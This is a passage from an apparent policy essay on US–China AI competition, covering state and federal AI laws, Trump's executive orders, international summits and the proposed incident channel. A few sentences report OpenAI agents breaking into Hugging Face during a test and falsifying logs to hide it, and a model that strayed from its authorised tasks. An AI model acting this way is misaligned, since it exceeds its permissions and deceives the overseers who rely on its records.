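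The race with China therefore seems to have had little influence on Newsom's veto. He may have had reasons he did not give, the most obvious being California's economy. His message began by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto, saying the bill would have put California's place as "the global hub of innovation" at risk. Companies that left California could have gone to Texas as easily as abroad.

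### The attempts to block state laws

In 2025 the companies moved from opposing one state's bill to asking the federal government to override state laws. In its submission for Trump's action plan, OpenAI warned that state rules could weaken American competitiveness and national security. Google asked for a federal law that would replace state laws on frontier models.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, a leading supporter, had said that America should out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Despite this argument, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, because senators of both parties did not want to stop states from protecting children and artists.

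OpenAI tried again in California, which was considering SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. In August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the space race if California had held back its aerospace industry.

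But Lehane asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government, not to free them from safety rules. He noted that OpenAI intended to sign the code, which he described as similar to what California was considering. If OpenAI could accept the European requirements, its complaint was about having to comply twice.

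Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks later, exactly a year after his earlier veto. The largest developers now have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law omits the liability provisions of SB 1047, but like that bill it applies only to developers of very large models, a limit Newsom had criticised. This suggests that he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered. Pressure from industry probably helped to make the duties lighter, but there is little evidence that fear of China did.

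In December 2025 Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. He called AI a strategic priority and said that companies needed a central source of approval (Hendrix, 2025, *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Days earlier he had agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* discussed the two decisions together. They are hard to reconcile if the aim was to stay ahead of China, since chips are what Chinese developers say they lack most.

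Later that month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which also requires the largest developers to have safety plans and report incidents. The state settled the final text in 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York regulated frontier models while Trump and his allies in Congress were trying to stop states from doing so.

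### The order Trump postponed in May 2026

The race argument had its clearest effect in Washington. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Mythos, because the model was very good at finding security holes in software. Officials then drafted an executive order under which developers could volunteer their most capable models for government tests up to 90 days before release. Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it a few hours before.

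Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI and told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Binkley's Associated Press report, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026), and Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* both give this explanation.

David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, phoned the president to object to an AI executive order. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, he warned that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and hand China the lead. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, adds that Sacks worried that a later administration might make the reviews compulsory, a concern that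 does not depend on competition with China.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason for the cancellation was that Trump "just hates regulation". Axios also reported that Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Musk denied lobbying against the order and said he still did not know what was in it, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

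Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a federal response could be. It was voluntary, and its text barred anyone from using it to create a licensing requirement. They accepted that the 90-day window was a real drawback, since a company that took part would release its model later than one that did not. They also passed on a concern that government testers might not keep up, as developers had recently released six models in three months.

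On 2 June, 12 days after the cancellation, Trump signed an almost identical order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) compares the two texts and finds that the review window shrank from 90 days to 30. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), kept the ban on mandatory licensing. The law firm Jones Walker took the shorter window as a sign that officials saw the review as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard.

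The race argument therefore probably helped shorten a voluntary review by two thirds, but did not stop it. Cameron (2026) writes in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that even the shorter version was a major change from Trump's earlier hands-off approach. Kahn reports that the White House had already cited national security to stop Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. The same concern that led Trump to postpone the order could thus also lead his officials to hold a model back.

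### The calls for a slower pace

In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. On 12 September 2026 he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the speed of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

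Trump rejected a slowdown. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees leadership in AI as a key part of the contest with China and wants little regulation so that the United States stays dominant. His allies called the executives' fears overblown or self-serving. A company near the front does gain if everyone slows down, but Anthropic's promise on evaluators put a burden on the company whether or not its competitors followed.

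In earlier disputes, companies had told politicians that rules would help China. Now the heads of leading AI companies were asking for restraint, and the president was telling them that China made it too risky for the country. After the events of May, it is hard to know whether his dislike of regulation alone would have led him to the same answer.

Congress did not act either. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Garekar describes Congress as divided and thinks major legislation is unlikely before a serious incident.

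On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump thus accepted a check on developers, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also rejected proposals to cooperate with Beijing, which would have been one way to find out whether China was willing to slow down.

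### China or the company next door

Before any of these exchanges, Anthropic provided the best evidence that competition weakens caution. In February 2026 it dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

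In most of the cases, it is unclear whether a safety measure would have survived without the rivalry. Anthropic's case is an exception. By making the pause depend on its lead, the company indicated that it would be more willing to stop if its competitors were further behind.

Those competitors are mostly American. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, according to tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute that Kahn cites. OpenAI offered it to partners on looser terms. Chinese models were further behind. If Anthropic had stopped work for two months, OpenAI would probably have passed it well before any Chinese company did.

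Frazier and Rozenshtein's point about the 90-day window also applies here, because when one developer waits for a review, the rival that releases first is most likely to be American. A national rule would remove the disadvantage of waiting by making every American company wait. This may be why OpenAI, which had fought state laws, called for mandatory national rules on 9 September 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Politicians who defeat such a rule by citing China also leave American companies racing each other.

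The companies still have to consider China, because a national rule would not stop Chinese developers. If China did not also slow down, the United States would lose its lead by slowing down for a year, but not by slowing down for a month or two. The case for waiting until Beijing agrees is therefore much stronger for a long pause than for a short review.

Disputes over laws and policies show what people were willing to say and sign, but a company's position on a law may not reflect how carefully it tests its models. No one can know whether Anthropic would have kept its old pledge once that became expensive. Better evidence would be how long companies test each model and which releases they hold back. The public record on this is limited, but it includes several pauses in 2026.

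In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). No law required these pauses, and neither company waited for China to do the same. The pauses show that competition does not always prevent caution. But they were short, and OpenAI's followed an embarrassing failure, so they do not show how much competition had already reduced caution.

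Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier.

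## AI summits and US–China talks, 2023 to 2026

While American politicians were citing China as a reason to avoid safety rules, officials from the two countries were meeting to discuss the dangers of AI. If the rivalry is a security dilemma, these talks could ease it, since each government acts partly on guesses about the other. The talks can do much less if either government mainly wants to stay ahead.

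### What talks can change

Talks can give rival states four things:

- Information about what the other side is building and how careful it is. Holding back makes sense only if each side trusts the other enough to do the same. Good information can raise that trust, though it can also lower it.
- A warning channel, which lets one government tell the other quickly that an event was an accident.
- Shared definitions, so that both governments know which systems and events a promise covers.
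- Verifiable limits, meaning promises that the other side can check. If inspectors would discover a secret project early, a state that held back could still catch up, so it would risk less by trusting its rival.

A warning helps only if a deliberate attacker would be less likely to send one. Suppose AI agents from one country shut down hospitals in the other, whose government sees a 50% chance that the shutdown was deliberate. It expects a warning 80% of the time after an accident but only 40% of the time after an attack, because an attacker would have to invent convincing evidence. If a warning arrives, the chance that the shutdown was deliberate falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or about 33%. If none arrives, it rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. If warnings were equally likely after attacks and accidents, the estimate would stay at 50% whether or not one arrived.

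These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the details of a channel matter. A warning needs evidence that is hard to fake, and both sides need to know when to expect a warning, or they cannot interpret its absence.

### Four international summits

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories' concerns included cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and China named a member of the report's advisory panel. The summit therefore gave governments some information and the beginnings of shared definitions. On the second day, a smaller group of governments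 and companies, which did not include China, agreed on an arrangement for testing new models.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was the closest any of the summits came to a limit on both American and Chinese developers, but each company sets its own level and no inspector checks the result. China's government took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement.

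The Paris summit in February 2025, led by France and India, gave more attention to investment and public benefit than to catastrophic risks. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

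US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He criticised European regulation at length and promised that the United States would build the most powerful AI systems with American chips. He also warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes, clearly meaning China.

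The Paris statement contained little about dangerous models, so the American refusal to sign it removed no safeguard. Vance's speech mattered more, because Chinese officials who wanted to know whether the United States would accept restraint heard its vice president describe AI as something to win.

In February 2026 more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi. They could agree because it was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI outright.

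### China's proposals for global rules

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. It calls for testing AI according to its level of risk, keeping it under human control, and discussing an international institution within the United Nations. It also opposes exclusive groups and the use of "technological monopolies" to disrupt the supply of AI technology. China published the initiative a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, and these passages clearly refer to such measures.

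In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to host in Shanghai. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed dialogue with the United States in September 2026 and repeated China's call for the UN to have the central role in governing AI.

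These proposals would serve China's interests as well as safety. The United States has one vote among 193 in the General Assembly, where many developing countries share China's complaint about unequal access to technology. An agreement on China's terms would also weaken US chip controls, and therefore the American lead. Washington could suspect the offer for much the same reason that Moscow suspected the Baruch Plan, though its safety rules could still be sensible.

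In 2024, the United States and China supported each other's UN resolutions on AI. The American resolution concerned safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one concerned help for countries with less AI capacity. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither set binding limits.

### Biden and Xi, from Woodside to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI and reopen military communication channels, which China had closed in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Officers could use those channels in a crisis caused by AI, although they were not designed for that purpose.

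The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese one. Each side described its approach to AI safety. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

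Tarun Chhabra, one of the two leaders of the American delegation in Geneva, wanted to discuss shared dangers with China, but he had also been a main architect of the controls restricting its supply of chips. American officials had said beforehand that their measures to protect technology were not open to negotiation.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, but China had not previously made one jointly with the United States.

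The Lima statement is the clearest limit the two countries have agreed on, but it is narrow. It requires a human to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but that person could still be acting on an AI system's mistake, such as a false report of incoming missiles that leaves a president ten minutes to respond. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command software to check that it is keeping the promise. Both governments probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want machines that could launch nuclear weapons by themselves.

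### Trump and Xi, from Busan to Washington

Trade dominated Trump and Xi's first meeting of Trump's second term, in Busan on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and the treatment of American chip companies. China's account of the meeting named AI as one area where the two countries could cooperate, but gave no details.

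In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. He and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also chartered two joint boards, one for trade and one for investment. The boards gave officials a reason to keep meeting, which later helped the talks on AI.

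AI became a formal subject when American and Chinese trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September to prepare for Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing the Chinese commerce ministry, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up an AI dialogue and held its first session during these talks. The ministry described it as the first dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had made an earlier attempt through other ministries at the 2024 Geneva meeting.

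The dialogue is now under the trade negotiators, Bessent and He, who are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly and have other reasons to meet. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt talks about AI accidents, and either side could use its cooperation on safety as leverage. Bessent also pushed hardest for the November chip rule, so, as in Geneva, a leading American negotiator on AI safety also advocated denying China chips.

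At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), he also wanted them to combine their strengths "rather than guarding against each other" and to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. Xi's request also had a commercial side, because the United States would presumably sell China better chips if it stopped guarding against China.

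### Two texts and two names

Both governments published the results on 26 September. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The State Council published the same wording on AI, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

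| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Term for the technology | Leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | No such agreement among the eight points |

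The two texts match closely on the dialogue's purpose and the channel, so the governments probably negotiated those sentences together. They differ most over the name. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied in a separate statement that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*, a syndicated report, says Beijing "valued" the term, which makes the reply sound warmer.

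Respecting another government's wording does not mean adopting it, and Chinese officials have continued to write "AI". The difference matters because a channel for "super intelligence incidents", read literally, might not cover an ordinary AI agent that breaks into a power company's network. The two governments probably both mean AI in general, but a careful agreement would define the term.

According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

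### Shenzhen and the "guardrails"

Bessent described the American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contacts between the two countries. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Testing is a sensible subject for rivals because a government can explain how it checks whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon without disclosing how to build the model, though some tests would reveal which attacks the government fears most.

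Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit and three days after the new American chip rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Three accounts of what they agreed about AI differ considerably.

In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account attributes no promise about AI to Trump and doesn't mention guardrails or military AI.

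Trump went further the next day, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that this was a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply to the two countries.

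Bessent gave the most specific account, in a television interview the same day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously. He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

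If China confirms it, the Shenzhen commitment would be broader than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, but also vaguer. An officer who spends a minute approving a computer's list of 500 targets is "involved" in the decision, and the word "major" could exclude a single drone strike. Both governments published the Lima commitment, but the Shenzhen one rests on an American official's summary.

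Some reports attribute the phrase "minimum guardrails" to the leaders, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase does not appear in the Chinese account, and Trump spoke of "joint" guardrails, so it is poor evidence of any agreed text.

The table rates each meeting by what it contributed to US–China relations. A dash means the main announced results included no such contribution.

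| Meeting | Information | Warning channel | Shared definitions | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 2023 | Talks promised | Military channels reopened | – | – |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Joint scientific report | – | Broad list of dangers | – |
| Geneva, 2024 | Views on safety | – | – | – |
| Seoul, 2024 | – | – | – | Company promises, unchecked |
| Lima, 2024 | – | – | – | Nuclear decisions, unchecked |
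| Paris, 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Busan, 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| New Delhi, 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Beijing, 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Washington, 2026 | First session of a new dialogue | Agreed but not designed | – | – |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | – | – | – | Military use, on the American account only |

No meeting produced a limit that the other side could verify.

### What the incident channel still lacks

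Axios reported that some people had compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

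Paul Triolo told VOA that a US–China AI channel would probably need its own technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. A diplomat can pass on a message at once but may not understand it, and an engineer who does may lack the authority to calm a president. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

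An open line also doesn't help if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

Triolo expects one trigger for a warning to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

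If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese website in July 2026 the way they broke into Hugging Face, Triolo's trigger would have called for a warning, but Chan's probably would not have if the damage was small. A low threshold produces many alerts, some of them embarrassing, while a high one leaves a government that discovers a smaller intrusion wondering why it was not warned.

A government also cannot give a warning before it knows what happened. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, but the company did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. VOA reported that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Even an honest American official might therefore have warned Beijing a week late and given it false evidence.

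Triolo therefore thinks that each country first needs a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. American rules are patchy and rest on state laws such as California's. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but it did not design those rules for autonomous AI agents.

Neither government has said whether the country that sends a warning must stop the system, hand over evidence or allow questions, or whether the country that receives it must refrain from retaliating. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a hotline was a step in the right direction, but that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion was not deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and eight years later signed an agreement that required each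 to notify the other immediately of certain nuclear accidents.

The next session of the dialogue could have dealt with some of this. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported that both sides had agreed to hold it on 27 November, after several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). The report appeared before that date, so it cannot confirm that the session took place. It is doubtful that the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen can substitute for it. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House's "next exchange" probably meant that meeting, but the Chinese commerce ministry had described a separate dialogue led by Bessent and He. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

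### Can diplomacy manage the rivalry?

On a hopeful reading, the two governments are learning to manage their rivalry. They have moved from a single unproductive session in Geneva to a standing dialogue between senior officials and a planned warning channel. The meeting in Shenzhen went ahead despite the new chip rule and the scandal at Nvidia. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it. Sam Bresnick of CSET thinks the most realistic immediate goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks, which both governments could have without giving anything up.

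Sceptics think diplomacy stays shallow because neither side will give up an advantage. Chris McGuire, who helped design the chip controls, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He believes the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to think it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

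Although Triolo criticizes those controls, he and McGuire expect roughly the same modest channel. They differ more over what would make it last, with Triolo stressing practical design and McGuire stressing how close the competition is. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

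Bessent's remarks support the sceptics. He said that the agreement about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in the same week he defended the restrictions on chips and remote access, which China wants Washington to relax. So far the governments have agreed only on steps that leave both positions unchanged.

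However, shallow agreements do not prove that both sides want primacy, because two frightened governments would also begin with statements and telephone lines. An offer to let the other side inspect its largest data centres would be a better test of either government's motives, but neither is known to have made one.

The Cold War offers some support for starting with limited agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Less than seven weeks later, they signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance, but they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Similarly, a foreign government can use satellites to locate large data centres, but not to see which models a company is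 training inside them.

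## Testing whether structure or advocacy produced the race

How much diplomacy can achieve depends on what keeps the rivalry going. If the two states' situation drives it, little short of inspections would ease it. If American advocates talked their government into a race, better information about China could do a good deal to ease it. If officials chose to seek a lead, they could also decide to stop. All three explanations can be partly true, but each would leave different evidence in the record.

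### The structural explanation

Realism, a school of international relations, explains what states do mainly by the lack of any authority above them. Its harsher version, offensive realism, holds that states gain as much power as they can because they never know what others will want later. Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI in a 2019 book chapter. Rendall and colleagues cite him among the writers who have argued that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world.

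For the United States and China, the argument needs three premises:

- Nobody can protect either state from the other.
- Neither can be sure what the other will want in twenty years.
- Advanced AI can greatly increase a state's military and economic power.

If all three are true, each state will try to get ahead, whatever lobbyists say. Britain and France also have no authority above them, and neither can predict the next twenty years, so the argument depends heavily on how much power AI will bring. Realists also disagree about how much power states will seek. Jervis thought that many states want only enough to be safe, so good inspections could satisfy them. Offensive realists doubt that a state can know how much is enough.

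Graham Allison of Harvard argues that war becomes likely when a rising state threatens to displace the leading one, a theory he calls the "Thucydides trap" after the Greek historian. According to He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, other scholars have found flaws in his choice of historical cases, though the theory remains popular with politicians in Washington.

### The race as an American construction

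Alexander Wendt argued in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) that states learn whom to fear from their dealings with each other, and that the lack of a higher authority does not make them rivals. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although neither could resist it. In the 1980s the United States sold military equipment to China, and no authority stood above the two countries then either. A realist would answer that both feared the Soviet Union more than each other.

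In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a narrower claim about AI, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that the two countries compete over AI. As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him, the story assumes that AI will speed up AI research, and that past some point the leader can keep or widen its lead. He accepts that such a point may come. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argue that American companies are running this race against each other and that China is not taking part.

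His explanation holds only if China's government is not racing to AGI, Americans have claimed that it is, and that claim changed what Washington did. There is good evidence for the first two conditions, but the third is much harder to establish.

Securitisation theory, which Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others developed in the 1990s, is useful for testing whether structure or advocacy produced the race. It treats security partly as something people do with words. A speaker presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the nation, and asks to set the normal rules aside. If the audience refuses, the attempt fails. An investigator therefore has to find out who spoke, who had to be convinced and which exceptional measure followed.

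Such attempts have had mixed results. Warnings about China did not save the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but chip controls won support in both parties.

He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications that discuss an "AI cold war", along with policy documents. They found that the phrase spread largely because officials and commentators treated AI as key to national security. They also report serious reasons for this view, such as the military uses of most AI and the difficulty of keeping software inside a border. People can exaggerate a real danger, so evidence of exaggeration doesn't show that officials and commentators invented the danger.

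### A lead that officials chose

Officials may also have wanted a lead for its own sake. If so, Sullivan had a real choice in 2022 when he gave up the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead.

This explanation depends on whether the older policy would have kept the United States safe. If officials had good reason to think it would not, they were responding to pressure, and the structural explanation accounts for their choice. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes Washington as "bent on preserving tech primacy" and the exchange with Beijing as a snowball. On that view, the American choice started the process and both sides' reactions enlarged it.

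### A story that comes true

A sound bank can fail if its customers hear that it is failing and all withdraw their money on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton used this example in 1948 to explain the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to make it true. Rendall and colleagues fear that race framing could work in the same way. They think China is probably not racing to superintelligence, but that it "may feel compelled to do so" if the story takes hold. This would happen in four steps:

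1. Americans come to believe that China is racing to superintelligence.
2. Washington acts on the belief by withholding chips and announcing that it intends to dominate.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that they face a bid for decisive advantage and start a superintelligence programme of their own.
4. Americans take the Chinese programme as proof that they were right.

Many Americans had reached the first step by 2025. Washington has also withheld chips and spoken of dominance, though partly for other reasons. Nobody has shown that Beijing has taken the third step. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that Chinese officials certainly know about the American talk of decisive advantage but have probably not thought through what it implies. He says a change might involve each government deciding that the contest depends on one or two companies and directing computing power to them.

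One account suggests how American statements could push China toward racing. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI action plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it is plausible that a threat from abroad would weaken people arguing for caution at home.

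This explanation combines the other three. A false story can start a race only if the two states already distrust each other and no one can reassure them, the conditions realists describe. The answer therefore also depends on the period studied. Once both governments have begun to race, their behaviour will look structural even if a story started it, so evidence from the early years is more useful.

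If talk of a race can start one, a convincing sign of restraint might prevent it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States share its research on keeping AI under control, even if China offers nothing in return. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This was in its own interest, because it did not want a Soviet officer to launch a missile without orders. Sharing safety research would also signal that the United States did not want a race.

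### What each explanation would lead one to expect

The table sets out six questions and the answer that would fit each simple explanation.

| Question | If structure caused the race | If advocates caused it | If officials chose primacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do both states react to each other? | Both answer the other's real gains | Americans answer Chinese plans that do not exist | Washington moves first and China answers |
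| Does policy follow breakthroughs or campaigns? | Breakthroughs by the rival | Campaigns and lobbying | Neither, since officials act to prevent breakthroughs |
| Does policy last across presidents? | Yes | It changes with whoever has access | Yes, if both parties want a lead |
| Do promoters gain? | Only by chance | Yes, and policy bends towards them | Sometimes, but officials overrule them |
| Do other pairs of states race? | Yes, wherever rivals have the means | Only where advocates are active | Only where a state could hope to lead |
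| Do private reasons match public ones? | Yes, both express fear | Often not, because promoters want something else | Not fully, because officials privately stress the lead |

### Do both states react to each other?

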